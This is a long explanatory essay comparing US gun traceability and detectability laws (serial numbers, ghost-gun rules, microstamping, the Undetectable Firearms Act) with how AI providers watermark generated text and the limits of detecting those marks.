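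The offence works because the law requires commercially made guns to carry a number in a particular place, and removing it tends to leave visible damage there. When AI output lacks a watermark, prosecutors have no similar evidence that someone removed one.

Federal judges have disagreed about whether it is constitutional to make possessing a gun with its serial number removed a crime. In *United States v. Marzzarella* (2010), the Third Circuit upheld the offence, partly because a gun works equally well with a serial number. In 2022 the Supreme Court changed the test for gun laws, requiring the government to show that a restriction fits the country's historical tradition. A few months later Joseph Goodwin, a federal judge in West Virginia, held the offence unconstitutional in the case of Randy Price, whom police had caught with such a pistol. Goodwin pointed out that guns did not have to carry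 serial numbers when the Second Amendment was adopted. He also gave the example of a law-abiding owner who removes the number from a lawfully bought gun and later leaves the gun to his daughter. She would commit a crime by knowingly keeping it, though neither of them had harmed anyone.

The Fourth Circuit, the court that had upheld James McFillin's conviction four decades earlier, reversed Goodwin's ruling in *United States v. Price* (2024). The majority held that the Second Amendment protects weapons in common use for lawful purposes, and that guns with obliterated numbers are not among them. It saw no compelling reason for a law-abiding person to want one. Goodwin's example shows that such a gun can have a law-abiding owner, but the majority was more realistic about who usually benefits from removing a number.

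Investigators can sometimes trace a gun even after someone has removed its serial number. Specialists in ATF's Obliterated Serial Number Program try to identify guns whose numbers have been destroyed or altered. ATF's fact sheet does not say how often they succeed, so it doesn't show how much removing a number protects an offender. Even when the specialists fail, the damage can still support a possession charge.

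### Guns that never had a number

The possession offence does not cover a gun that never had a number. ATF calls a gun "privately made" if someone other than a licensed manufacturer completed it and it has no manufacturer's serial number. People commonly call these guns "ghost guns".

Kits made such guns much easier to produce. A typical kit contained most of the parts and an unfinished frame or receiver, often sold as "80%" complete. ATF had not considered some of these unfinished parts to be firearms, so companies could sell them without a serial number, a licence or a background check. The law was aimed at manufacturers and did not cover buyers who finished the guns at home. Similarly, the developer of an open-weight model cannot control how people run it once they have downloaded it. Some people have since used 3D printers to make the frame themselves.

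ATF responded with a rule that took effect on 24 August 2022. It treats a kit as a firearm if a person can "readily" turn it into a working gun, and it treats some partly complete frames and receivers the same way. Companies that sell these products must have a licence, put serial numbers on the products and check buyers' backgrounds. A licensed dealer who acquires an unmarked gun must have it marked within seven days, or before passing it on if that is sooner. People who make guns for their own use still don't have to number them.

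Manufacturers and gunsmiths sued, arguing that the rule covered things Congress had not called firearms. Two lower courts agreed, but in March 2025 the Supreme Court reversed those decisions by seven votes to two in *Bondi v. VanDerStok*. The Gun Control Act covers a "weapon" that "may readily be converted" to fire, and it expressly includes starter guns. Justice Neil Gorsuch reasoned that people name manufactured objects after their intended function, so an unfinished object can already be a weapon if its purpose is obvious. He found that some kits take no more time and effort to make operable than a starter gun does. He also thought the duty to number guns would make little sense if it applied only to finished frames and receivers.

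Justice Clarence Thomas objected in dissent that the act mentions conversion when it defines weapons but not when it refers to frames and receivers. In his view, an object that someone could turn into a frame is not yet a frame. His argument about the wording is serious, but his reading would let sellers avoid the marking duty by leaving the last stage of manufacture to the customer.

The court rejected only the challengers' claim that the rule's definitions were inconsistent with the act in every application. It left open whether particular kits or parts might fall outside the act, and it did not decide whether the rule violated the Constitution.

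### How many unnumbered guns police find

Police recovered and reported 92,702 suspected privately made firearms between 2017 and 2023, according to ATF's *Privately Made Firearms*. The annual total rose from 1,629 to 27,490. ATF linked the recoveries to about 1,692 homicide-related offences and 4,106 other violent crimes. California accounted for 55 percent of recoveries between 2017 and 2021 but 39 percent in the next two years, as recoveries elsewhere grew faster.

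ATF calls these reports "traces", but the vast majority of these guns have no marking that could lead to a dealer, so their traces only record that the guns were recovered.

The figures are hard to interpret for other reasons too. ATF attributes part of the rise to police learning to recognise and report homemade guns, and it thinks many recoveries still go unreported. Conversion devices, small parts that make a semi-automatic gun fire automatically, inflate the total. They made up nearly 13 percent of the items recorded between 2019 and 2023. The 2023 total equals roughly 4 percent of all trace requests that year, so most of the guns police submit still come from the commercial trade.

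The count barely changed between 2022, when it was 27,232, and 2023, the first full year of the rule. This is weak evidence either that the rule did not reduce the number of homemade guns, as opponents could argue, or that it stopped the rise, as supporters could argue. Reporting was still improving, and people could still use kits they had bought before the rule took effect.

### The federal rule in 2026

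President Trump ordered a review of his predecessor's gun regulations in February 2025. AmmoLand's *ATF to Keep Biden Era Frames and Receivers Rule in Place* (2026) reported that by April 2026 the government had told the plaintiffs' lawyers it would not replace the rule on frames and receivers. ATF's *New Era of Reform Questions and Answers* was less definite in May, saying that the agency was still reviewing its more technically challenging rules and would publish a proposal if it found that changes were needed.

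On 17 August 2026 Reed O'Connor, a federal judge in Texas, held parts of the ATF rule unconstitutional. He had also ruled against it before the Supreme Court took up the case. Reuters' *Biden-era ‘ghost guns’ restrictions are unconstitutional, US judge rules* (2026) reports that he found the rule infringes the right to make and repair personal guns by restricting access to the necessary parts. The government had compared the rule to colonial laws on testing gun barrels and storing gunpowder. O'Connor rejected the comparison because those laws addressed accidents and defective products, while the ATF rule is meant to help police trace guns and to keep guns from people who are not allowed to have them.

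Judge O'Connor also found the rule too vague. ATF weighs eight factors, including time, expertise, equipment and expense, to decide whether someone can readily finish an item. O'Connor objected that this does not establish when a piece of metal or plastic becomes a firearm, according to TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic legally...* (2026). People who might face prosecution need to know where the line is, but sellers can also use a precise line to work out exactly how much work to leave undone, which is how "80%" frames became a product.

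The ruling protects only the manufacturer Defense Distributed and members of the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, from ATF's enforcement of the disputed definitions, and only for four of the company's products. The definitions still apply to everyone else, as The Firearm Blog's *Federal Judge Rules Biden-Era ‘Ghost Gun’ Rule Unconstitutional* points out. At least 17 states and the District of Columbia also regulated some aspect of privately made firearms, according to ATF's study of these guns.

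### Stamping a number on the cartridge case

Police often have no gun to trace, only the spent cartridge cases that a semi-automatic pistol ejects when it fires. California tried to make those cases traceable with a 2007 law that required new models of semi-automatic pistol to stamp the gun's make, model and serial number on each case in microscopic characters. With this technique, called microstamping, an examiner could read the characters and start a trace without the gun.

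The duty did not take effect until May 2013, when the state certified that patents no longer prevented manufacturers from using the technology. Manufacturers said that they could not comply reliably, and they did not put microstamping pistols on the California market. They could still sell models that the state had approved earlier, so by refusing to comply they lost sales of new models but stayed in the market. The industry also asked the courts to strike down the law, arguing that compliance was impossible. The California Supreme Court rejected that argument in 2018, but manufacturers still did not introduce microstamping pistols.

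In March 2023 a federal judge, Cormac Carney, temporarily blocked the requirement because it in effect kept newer pistols from Californians. Later that year the state passed another law, which would prohibit dealers from selling semi-automatic pistols that do not microstamp. The ban would start on 1 January 2028, about twenty years after the first law, and only if the state's justice department finds the technology viable.

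Microstamping would make a fired case as useful for tracing as the gun's serial number, but the trace would still lead only to the first retail buyer. Older pistols would remain in circulation for decades, so even a successful mandate would cover few shootings at first.

### Keeping a sample from every new gun

Maryland tried to use marks that guns already make. When a gun fires, its metal parts leave scratches and impressions on the cartridge case. Examiners compare these marks under a microscope to judge whether two cases came from the same gun. From 2000, Maryland required manufacturers to supply a test-fired case with each new handgun. If police later found a case at a shooting, they could in principle match it to the sample and learn who had bought the gun. New York ran a similar programme from 2001 to 2012.

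Maryland law required manufacturers to send cartridge cases for the database, and each sample had a sales record, but the state lacked a reliable way to find the right match. The state stopped photographing the cases in 2007, although manufacturers still had to send them, and hundreds of thousands piled up in an old fallout shelter. Maryland repealed the requirement in 2015. The *Baltimore Sun* reported that year that the programme had cost about $5 million and had not solved a single crime.

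A National Research Council committee had already advised against a national database of test-fired cartridge cases in *Ballistic Imaging* (2008). American dealers sell millions of new guns a year, and the committee expected a computer search of so many samples to return too many similar candidates. Different brands of ammunition can also take different marks from the same gun, so a test-fired case may not resemble the one at a crime scene. The committee also said researchers had not fully established that every gun leaves unique and reproducible marks. It recommended improving the existing network for crime-scene evidence and studying microstamping, which would let examiners read a number on the case instead of judging whether scratches are similar.

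That existing network is ATF's National Integrated Ballistic Information Network, which compares digital images of cartridge cases from shootings and from guns police have recovered. In fiscal year 2025 it took in 623,142 new entries and produced 193,269 leads, or possible links based on the images. It recorded 3,849 hits, which are links an examiner has confirmed by comparing the actual cases. Examiners do not check every lead this way, so the low number of hits does not mean the other leads were wrong.

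The network can show that the same gun was probably fired in two shootings, even if the gun was homemade and never had a serial number, but it does not identify the gun's buyer. It can be useful even if it covers only a small share of the country's guns, because a gun used in one shooting may well be used in another. By contrast, most of the guns in Maryland's collection would never be used in a crime, and the collection did not include older guns or guns bought in other states.

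## Laws against undetectable firearms

The Undetectable Firearms Act of 1988 prohibits people in the United States from making, selling or owning a gun that airport-style screening would miss. It is meant to help guards find a gun before a crime, whereas serial numbers help police after one. The act did not ban any gun that was mass-produced when Congress passed it.

### The fear of plastic pistols

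According to The Volokh Conspiracy, an American legal blog, the *Washington Post* ran a column in January 1986 headlined "Qaddafi Buying Austrian Plastic Pistol". The pistol was the Glock 17, which has a plastic frame and was then little known in America. Other reports called it frighteningly easy to smuggle past airport security, and it became known as the "hijacker's special".

The pistol was in fact mostly steel. *The Glock 17 Pistol* (1986), an article in the National Rifle Association's magazine *American Rifleman*, reported that it contained 19 ounces of steel, about 83 percent of its weight. This was about five times as much metal as in the reference object in the later law. The press also left out that airport detectors and their operators often missed all-metal pistols too, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Undetectable Firearms Act* (2024). The screening was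 therefore at least part of the problem.

Congress went ahead with the ban because it expected real plastic guns to be developed. William Hughes, the bill's sponsor, predicted that such guns, "once perfected, will become the weapons of choice for terrorists and criminals" (Los Angeles Times, *House Panel OKs Five-Year Ban on Plastic Firearms*, 1988). Supporters had argued at a 1986 hearing that a ban need not hold back gun design, since even a mainly plastic gun could contain something that scanners would detect (summarised in House Subcommittee on Crime, *Firearms That Can Escape Detection*, 1986).

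### The metal test and the X-ray test

U.S. Congress' *Undetectable Firearms Act of 1988* (1988) sets two tests, and a gun must pass both.

The metal test compares a gun with a reference object called the Security Exemplar, 3.7 ounces (about 105 grams) of a specified stainless steel in the shape of a handgun. With its grips, stocks and magazines removed, the gun must be at least as detectable as the Exemplar to a walk-through metal detector calibrated to detect the Exemplar.

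The X-ray test applies to each major component: the barrel, the slide or cylinder, and the frame or receiver. Each must produce an image that accurately shows its shape in the kind of X-ray machine airports commonly use. This rules out guns disguised as other objects, such as pens. The act allows makers to add barium sulfate, a compound that shows up on X-rays, to plastic parts so they can pass.

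The metal test applies to the whole gun. The Gun Control Act treats a frame or receiver as a firearm by itself, but the 1988 act does not. A plastic frame is therefore legal if the complete gun has enough metal and the frame shows up properly on an X-ray.

The act applies to "any person", including people who make guns at home and need not put serial numbers on them. It bans making, importing, selling, transferring or possessing an undetectable gun, and a knowing violation carries up to five years in prison. It exempts older guns and military and intelligence weapons, and it lets licensed manufacturers possess a gun to test whether it is detectable.

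### Why this is a performance standard

A performance standard specifies what a product must do in a test and leaves the design to the maker. The Montreal convention on plastic explosives, by contrast, specifies what manufacturers must put in the product.

The House's first version of the gun bill came closer to prescribing what a gun must contain. It would have banned any gun with less than 3.7 ounces of electromagnetically detectable metal. White House papers in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *11/10/1988 [H.R. 4445] (Undetectable Firearms Act of 1988)* (1988) show that the administration considered a Justice Department draft technically better, partly because it used the reference object. The papers contain no explanation, but a likely reason is that a detector's response depends on the type and shape of the metal as well as its weight. Guards rely on the detector's signal, which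 can differ between two guns with equal amounts of metal.

The act requires a calibrated metal detector to sense a gun at least as well as it senses a reference object containing 3.7 ounces of steel. People often summarise this as a requirement that every gun contain 3.7 ounces of steel, but a maker can use any metal, in any amount and position, that meets the standard. As detectors improve, the government can allow guns with less metal without new legislation, but the act does not let it require more.

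A standard like this is useful only if someone runs the test, and the 1988 law covered detectors as well as guns. It gave the Attorney General and the secretaries of the Treasury and Transportation six months to identify equipment that could detect the reference object and distinguish it from harmless metal items people carry. They then had to install the equipment on a schedule at the checkpoints their agencies ran or regulated.

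The act does not help where there is no checkpoint, such as on a street, because a gun that meets the standard is as easy to hide there as one that does not. A checkpoint can also fail if staff set the detector to ignore objects as small as the reference object or wave people through after an alarm. Stadiums and local courthouses may use the same kind of detector, but the act did not require its installation at checkpoints outside federal control.

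Checkpoints have become much more common since 1988. NAAUSA (2024), an association of federal prosecutors, told senators in a letter that the National Football League announced in 2011 that it would use metal detectors at all its stadiums, and that baseball, basketball and ice hockey followed after the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013. The rule against undetectable guns therefore protects more places than it did when Congress wrote it.

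### Renewals up to 2031

Congress set the act to expire after ten years. It extended the act in 1998, 2003, 2013 and March 2024, according to the notes in Counsel Stack's *18 U.S.C. · Chapter 44*. The ban now expires on 8 March 2031.

The ban almost lapsed before its latest renewal. In July 2023 the Senate passed a defence bill that would have made it permanent, but the House version had no such provision and negotiators dropped it. Short-term extensions in two spending bills kept the law in force, according to *Reed, Grassley Lead Effort to Renew the Undetectable Firearms Act*, from the Office of Senator Jack Reed, although NAAUSA told senators that it had lapsed in December 2023. Security officials from the major sports leagues lobbied for renewal, saying that a lapse would make it harder for them to keep guns out of stadiums.

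### Has the act had any effect?

Prosecutors seldom use the federal ban on undetectable firearms. Between 2000 and 2016, no criminal case in the federal district courts had a violation of the ban among its five leading charges. The Congressional Research Service also found that courts convicted 146 people under the Undetectable Firearms Act's penalty clause between 2000 and 2022, or about six a year. Both figures can be correct if prosecutors mostly add the charge to more serious ones.

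NAAUSA argues that there are few prosecutions because the act deterred manufacturers from creating undetectable guns. John Donohue, a Stanford law professor who supported renewal, also told The Trace, a news site that covers gun violence, that the act deters companies from developing weapons meant to get past detectors.

This is plausible, since a gun company could lose its licence and could hardly sell an illegal product in secret. But there would also be few prosecutions if no company had ever wanted to make such a gun, and NAAUSA's letter does not name any design that a manufacturer gave up because of the law. The original bill was easy to pass because it affected nothing on sale, and the National Rifle Association did not oppose it for that reason. The law's effect is very hard to measure because the market looked the same before and after the act.

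Rick Vasquez, a former ATF firearms expert, told The Trace that the act and its enforcement are overwhelmingly symbolic. In his view, the machines now in use detect any firearm, with or without metal. House Republicans made the same argument in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Ogles (2024), which urged Congress to invest in scanners instead.

Vasquez's argument is strongest for airports, which have body scanners, and weaker for places that rely on walk-through metal detectors, as the sports leagues say they do. Donohue made a similar distinction. He thought the act mattered little for crime in general but a great deal for planes, courthouses and stadiums.

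The Transportation Security Administration found a record 6,737 guns at airport checkpoints in 2023, which shows that many people carry detectable guns into screening. The count excludes guns that screeners missed, so it does not show how many got through.

### What 3D printing changed

In May 2013 the company Defense Distributed published design files for the Liberator, a single-shot pistol that a 3D printer could make almost entirely from plastic. The State Department ordered the company to take the files down under a law on arms exports, and a long court fight followed.

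The Congressional Research Service's *Gun Control* (2018) concluded that the Liberator's design did not appear to violate the 1988 act, because it included enough steel. However, the act does not require the steel to be in a part that the gun needs to fire. Someone can therefore make a gun that meets the standard, then remove the steel and still fire it. Possessing the gun without the steel is a crime, but the police can enforce that ban only if they find the gun.

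The few licensed manufacturers with factories had little reason to exploit this gap. Home printing made it possible for people to make guns even if they have no business to lose and a regulator cannot inspect them. If the act worked mainly by deterring companies, as its supporters say, it should work less well on these people.

So far the threat seems to be small. According to The Trace, a 2021 Justice Department audit found that some printed designs could hypothetically be undetectable, but that few 3D-printed guns of any kind had been used in crimes. In 2018 the National Rifle Association and the firearms industry's trade association argued that existing law was enough because criminals were unlikely to go to the cost and trouble of printing a gun. The cost argument has weakened since then. Some printers now sell for a few hundred dollars, and the number in use worldwide has grown from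 about 30,000 in 2012 to more than 3 million, according to an industry estimate in ABC News' *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (2026).

### The dispute over individual parts

Supporters of a stricter law want to require that the detectable metal be in parts the gun cannot work without. Congress blocked an attempt to add this requirement to the act in 2013, and several later bills failed.

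The current proposal is U.S. Congress' *Undetectable Firearms Modernization Act* (2025), a bill introduced by Representative Madeleine Dean. Under the bill, a firearm's major components alone would have to produce a magnetic field as strong as that of 3.7 ounces of the specified steel. The bill would drop the physical reference object and replace "x-ray machines" with the detection devices that airports commonly use, so the law could keep up with new scanners. Congress Docket's *Undetectable Firearms Modernization Act* (2025), a legislative tracker page, lists no action after the bill's referral to the House Judiciary Committee on 27 June 2025, the day Dean introduced it.

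Opponents fear that rules about parts would end up banning ordinary guns with plastic in them. In their letter, the House Republicans cited an early ATF proposal on frames and receivers that they said could have given each gun a dozen or more regulated parts. They called this potentially "the largest gun ban in history", because anyone whose gun had one small plastic "major component" might then have broken the law.

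How serious this objection is depends on the bill's wording. A 2018 bill would have required major components to be made wholly of material that a metal detector can sense, which would seem to rule out the plastic frames on millions of lawful pistols. Dean's bill counts the major components together, so a pistol with a plastic frame and a heavy steel slide should pass. Under the present act, the plastic part in the letter's example fails only if its X-ray image is inaccurate or the whole gun has too little metal. The letter's warning that an agency can widen a criminal law by redefining one of its terms is stronger.

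New York and California have passed laws that move the check from the gun to the 3D printer. New York's law, signed in May 2026, provides for a panel of experts to set standards for software that compares each print job with a library of gun parts and rejects close matches. Printers would have to include the software from 2029, or later if the panel finds that the technology isn't ready. California's governor signed a similar bill in September (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs new bills to further prevent gun violence*, 2026). These laws require printers to refuse to make gun parts, rather than requiring the parts to be detectable. Bill Decker, who chairs the Association of 3D Printing, supports the legislation but told the Associated Press that "it's not going to work", because criminals will alter their designs or print elsewhere. He also expects stricter software to block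 more harmless objects.

### What a performance standard for AI marks would need

A performance standard for AI marks would let each provider choose its own technique, as long as a detector could still find the mark after ordinary handling. The standard would need a reference test, a threshold and a place where somebody checks for the mark.

The reference test would serve the same purpose as the steel handgun. Testers could take a fixed collection of marked outputs, compress, crop and lightly edit them as content normally is, and then run the detector. They would also need unmarked, human-made content to measure false positives. Metal detectors are already tested in a similar way. A standard from the Office of Justice Programs, part of the US Justice Department, uses large, medium and small test objects along with innocuous items, and includes a trial near metal walls and moving metal doors.

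The threshold would state what share of marked items the detector must find, and at what false positive rate. Without both numbers, a legal duty to make marks "robust", such as the EU's, lets providers decide how robust is enough. The government can accept less metal in guns as metal detectors improve, but a regulator of AI could have to demand stronger marks as methods of removing them improve. An AI law would therefore need a power to tighten the standard, which the 1988 act lacks.

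Checkpoints are the hardest part to supply. Air travellers have to walk through a metal detector, but a picture can go from one phone to another without being checked. Social networks, search engines and newsrooms are the nearest thing to checkpoints, and lawmakers would have to require or persuade them to check. A metal detector works on every manufacturer's guns because they all contain metal, but a watermark detector finds only the marks it was built to read. AI providers would therefore have to adopt a common mark or give every checkpoint a detector for their own.

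## Watermarks in AI-generated text

A mark on text has to survive copying and pasting, which leaves behind anything attached to the original file. AI providers therefore put the mark in the choice of words, by controlling some of the randomness in how a model picks them. Google has done this in its Gemini chatbot since 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI, which make Claude and ChatGPT, followed in 2026, when EU law began to require providers to mark text.

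### A secret key instead of dice

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains the method with the unfinished sentence "The weather today was cold and". The next word is likely to be "overcast" or "grey", but not "sugary", and readers will rarely care which of the two likely words they get. Normally a random number settles the choice. With a watermark, the system computes that number from a secret key and the last few words. The text still looks just as random, but anyone with the key can repeat the computation and check whether the words match the resulting numbers.

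Anthropic compares watermarking text to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The players would notice no difference, but an observer who knew pi and had a record of every move could work out afterwards where the rolls came from.

The idea goes back to autumn 2022, when the computer scientist Scott Aaronson was working at OpenAI. Aaronson, in *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking*, a blog post of August 2026, says that as far as he knows his was the first proposal for watermarking a language model. He never published a paper on it, but Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal2*, set out the method. The key and the last few tokens give each candidate token a number R, which behaves as if someone had drawn it evenly from between 0 and 1. If p is the probability that the model gives the token, the system picks the candidate with the largest value of

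R^(1/p).

Suppose "overcast" has a probability of 0.6 and "grey" 0.4, and the key assigns them the numbers 0.5 and 0.8. "Overcast" scores 0.5^(1/0.6), or 0.31, and "grey" scores 0.8^(1/0.4), or 0.57, so the system writes "grey", which has the higher score. The key produces different numbers after different words, so "overcast" may score higher in another context. Over many contexts, the system chooses "overcast" 60 percent of the time, the same probability the model gave it.

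The detector recomputes R for each token in a text and scores the token as −ln(1 − R), which is high when R is close to 1. In unmarked text the scores average 1, because the writer's choices have nothing to do with the key. Marked text scores higher because the scheme tended to select tokens with a large R. The detector does not need the user's request or the model's probabilities, which it could not reconstruct from an excerpt posted on a website. Aaronson calls detecting the watermark without them the main technical problem that his scheme solved.

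The lower the probability the model gave a token, the more evidence that token adds on average. A token with a probability of 1/2 scores 1 + 1/2 on average, and one with a probability of 1/4 scores 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4, or about 2.1. A token that was certain to come next scores 1 on average, the same as a token in unmarked text, so it provides no evidence of a watermark.

### From the first proposal to SynthID-Text

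Hendrik Kirchner, a colleague of Aaronson's, built and tested the scheme at OpenAI, but the company's leaders decided against using it. Aaronson says they worried mostly that customers would dislike watermarking and switch to a competitor that did not use it. OpenAI gave other reasons after the *Wall Street Journal* reported on the unused detector in August 2024. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI has a "highly accurate" ChatGPT text detector* (2024), the company said the detector was "trivial" to get around and might be unfair to some groups, such as non-native English speakers.

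In 2023 other researchers published a simpler scheme, known as the green list. At each step, the system uses the key and the preceding text to sort all tokens into a green list and a red list, then raises the probability of the green ones before it picks. The detector only has to count green tokens. But the system no longer picks tokens with the model's original probabilities. Sander and colleagues call such schemes distortionary, because they trade quality for detectability. Aaronson's scheme is distortion-free, meaning that each token keeps the model's probability on average over all possible keys.

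This distinction lay behind a public quarrel in August 2026. John Gruber, who writes a well-known blog about Apple, attacked Anthropic's watermark, saying it adulterated Claude's text. Aaronson replied that there was never an original text to adulterate, because before the random draw there is only a "cloud of probabilities", and the key selects one of many texts the model could equally well have written. One of Aaronson's readers pointed out that Gruber seemed to have relied on an explanation of the green-list method, and that his worry would have been partly justified if Anthropic had used that method.

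*Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, by the cryptographers Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir, improves Aaronson's scheme so that nobody without the key can feasibly tell marked text from unmarked text, however many samples they examine. The detector works on any unbroken stretch of text if the model made enough random choices in generating it.

Google DeepMind published SynthID-Text in *Nature* in 2024. The system chooses each token through a knockout tournament. It draws candidates using the model's own probabilities, then settles each match using numbers computed from the key and the recent text. Absurd words rarely win because the model rarely draws them as candidates. According to Nature Asia, SynthID-Text has two modes, one that preserves text quality and one that slightly reduces it for a stronger watermark.

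Google tested the quality-preserving mode in a trial of about 20 million Gemini responses. It watermarked some of them, compared how often users clicked thumbs up or thumbs down on marked and unmarked responses, and found no statistically significant difference. In a separate controlled study, people who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side also saw no difference in quality. These ratings are a crude measure, and many users never click them, but a general decline in quality would probably have shown up in a trial this large.

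A distortion-free watermark still reduces the variety of a model's answers. *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (樊, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report, gives an example from Li Xiang, first author of the paper on OpenAI's new watermark, in which a model is equally likely to call the weather "warm" or "cold". Half of all possible keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70 percent and the other half lower it to 30 percent, so the average across keys is still 50 percent. But a provider uses one key, which favors one of the two words in this context, so someone who asks the same question repeatedly will get more similar answers. In Aaronson's original scheme, the same key and the same preceding words always produce the same token.

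Designers can reduce this effect by adding some fresh randomness to each choice, but that weakens the watermark. Sander and colleagues prove that no distortion-free watermark can gain more evidence from a token than the entropy it removes. Entropy measures how unpredictable a choice is. A choice between two equally likely words has one bit of entropy, and a choice with only one possible outcome has none. A false positive rate of one in a thousand requires about ten bits of evidence, since ten coin flips have 1,024 possible outcomes. A watermark that removed a tenth of a bit from each token would need at least about 100 tokens to reach that rate.

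### Why short texts defeat the detector

Every's *Claude’s Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026) uses a 55-word paragraph to illustrate the problem. A writer could easily swap only eight of its words for others. Seven of those eight words match the key in the marked version, and four match in an ordinary version. Chance alone would produce seven or more matches in 9 cases out of 256, so about one human-written paragraph in 28 would look as if it carried the mark.

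The green list makes the general rule easy to work out. Suppose the key puts half of all tokens on the green list. An unmarked text of n tokens then contains n/2 green ones on average, with a standard deviation of √(n/4). The detector measures how many standard deviations a text lies above the average:

z = (count − n/2) / √(n/4)

Suppose the watermark raises the share of green tokens to 65 percent. The last column of this table shows how many marked texts a detector would catch if it reported every text with a z of 3 or more.

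| Tokens | Average z of a marked text | Chance that an unmarked text scores as high | Marked texts caught at z ≥ 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.1 | 1 in 60 | about 20% |
| 100 | 3.0 | 1 in 700 | about half |
| 200 | 4.2 | 1 in 90,000 | about 90% |
| 400 | 6.0 | 1 in a billion | over 99% |

Every row has the same share of green tokens, and only the length changes. Because z grows with the square root of the length, a text must be four times as long to double z.

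A platform could raise the threshold to wrongly flag fewer human writers, but it would then miss more than half of watermarked 100-token comments, because comments that short contain little evidence of a watermark.

Real watermarks are also harder to detect in shorter passages. OpenAI tested its watermark, textGrain, on passages about psychology at a target false positive rate of 1 percent, and detected it in about 80 percent of 200-token passages and 95 percent of 400-token passages (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*). Two hundred tokens, also a threshold in the EU's rules, is about 150 words, which is longer than most social media posts and many emails.

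Sander and colleagues, who work at Meta, got better results for the same watermark. With their version of textGrain, they detected 89 percent of 200-token answers at a false positive rate of one in a thousand, and SynthID-Text did equally well. They tested a small open-weight model on requests for simple explanations, which leave a lot of freedom in wording. The gap between the two companies' figures suggests that a detection rate means little unless the model, subject and settings are known.

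### Fixed answers, proofreading and code

Length matters only because longer texts usually contain more free choices of words. A watermark in a long text with few such choices can be as hard to detect as one in a short text. Anthropic gives the example of a sentence that names Isaac Newton's most famous work as *Principia*. The next word has to be "Mathematica", so the watermark cannot affect it.

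Under the green-list formula, this quickly weakens the evidence. Suppose the model has any choice for only half of the tokens in a text. The fixed tokens fall on the green list about half of the time by chance, which lowers the overall share of green tokens from 65 to 57.5 percent. At 400 tokens, z drops from 6.0 to 3.0, the same as for 100 tokens of free prose. The result is the same if a person writes half of a document and Claude writes the other half. When Claude only corrects grammar and punctuation, nearly all of the words are the person's, and a detector may not pick up the few corrections at all.

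A green-list system could try to force green tokens into predictable text, but Gu, Wang and colleagues point out in *Invisible Entropy* that this disrupts the natural flow. In arithmetic, it would produce wrong answers. Designers have instead tried marking only the less predictable tokens, or giving them more weight in the detector. Both methods need an estimate of how predictable each token was. Getting that estimate from the original model is slow and takes a lot of computing power, so Gu and colleagues propose a way to do it without the original model. The Meta team's earlier watermark used a separate model.

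OpenAI found that detection rates were "substantially lower" for mathematics than for psychology. Experts disagree more about how well code can carry a watermark. Anthropic says code generally carries less of the watermark than other text, because changing one term often breaks a program. It says the mark will appear mainly in arbitrary choices, such as the wording of comments. Aaronson thinks most code leaves plenty of freedom, because programmers choose variable names and spacing and can write either c=a+b or c=b+a.

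Both can be right, since a long program may contain many arbitrary choices even if each line contains few. Repetition also makes watermarks in code harder to detect. Code often repeats the same short sequences, and the detector that Sander and colleagues describe counts each repeated combination only once, because the key would give it the same score every time. A 400-token program can therefore contain much less evidence of a watermark than an essay of the same length.

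### What the providers do now

Anthropic announced on 14 August 2026 that future Claude models would use a version of SynthID-Text. According to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection*, it also began adding the watermark to older models, for which the EU's transition period ran until 2 December. By early December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models that mark text, from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2. Six of the older ones may not mark text reliably if a developer changes the default sampling settings. Most Claude models also add the watermark when customers use them through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services.

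Claude's watermark carries no information about the user, the user's organisation or the conversation. It resembles the taggants in Swiss explosives, which identify the manufacturer but often can't be traced to a buyer. Anthropic chose this design, although a multi-bit watermark could carry such information. When a reader suggested adding a timestamp, Aaronson found the idea interesting. Another reader predicted that providers would eventually add user identities, whatever they promise now. A longer message would need more text, so a short answer could not reliably identify its user.

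Anthropic also says that its detector estimates the likelihood that Claude was involved in a text at some point, but can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited. The detector finds only Anthropic's own watermark. A translation by Claude carries the watermark even if a person wrote the original, because Claude chose every word of the translation.

OpenAI announced its text watermark, textGrain, on 5 October 2026, four years after Aaronson's proposal. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking an early technology with "significant limitations". The company planned to mark eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the EU over the following weeks. Developers anywhere can turn the watermark on for some models, but it is off by default. According to 樊's article, OpenAI's tests found that its model Astra performed practically as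 well on benchmarks with the watermark as without it.

OpenAI watermarks text only in the EU, which leaves a gap because text crosses borders more easily than explosives do. Someone in the United States can generate an article in ChatGPT without a watermark and publish it in France. Anthropic marks text worldwide, but says it does so because it has no lasting way to limit the watermark by region.

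Google announced its text watermark, SynthID-Text, in Google DeepMind's *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (2024), before any law required one. The watermark was still running in Gemini in October 2026, according to Sander and colleagues. Meta has released its own watermark, TextSeal, and a successor with published code. Google limits who may use its text detector, while Meta does not.

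The sequence of events is fairly good evidence that a mandate can change what companies do. OpenAI had a working watermark but chose not to use it. By Aaronson's account, this was mainly because a company might lose customers to its competitors if it were the only one marking its text. Requiring every provider by law to mark its text removes most of that risk. Google's earlier start shows that a company can also decide the risk is acceptable.

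A good watermarking algorithm does not guarantee a detectable mark, because the techniques providers use to make their models faster can weaken it. In speculative decoding, for example, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all at once, replacing the first one it rejects. In the Meta tests, about a third of the tokens were chosen at this checking stage. Earlier watermarks left these tokens unmarked or marked them with a different key.

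Sander and colleagues measured how much this matters, again on 200-token answers at a false positive rate of one in a thousand. Without changes to the speed-up, detection fell from 89 to 50 percent for SynthID-Text and from 89 to 67 percent for textGrain. OpenAI's own method for combining the two techniques kept textGrain at 84 percent, but the model then produced about 5 percent fewer tokens per round. Meta's new watermark, TextSeal2, fell only from 91 to 89 percent. These results show that a regulator would need to test the system people use, since the published algorithm may perform much better. However, Meta was testing its own product against its rivals', and on small models, so the figures don't show how well Gemini's or Claude's watermark works in practice.

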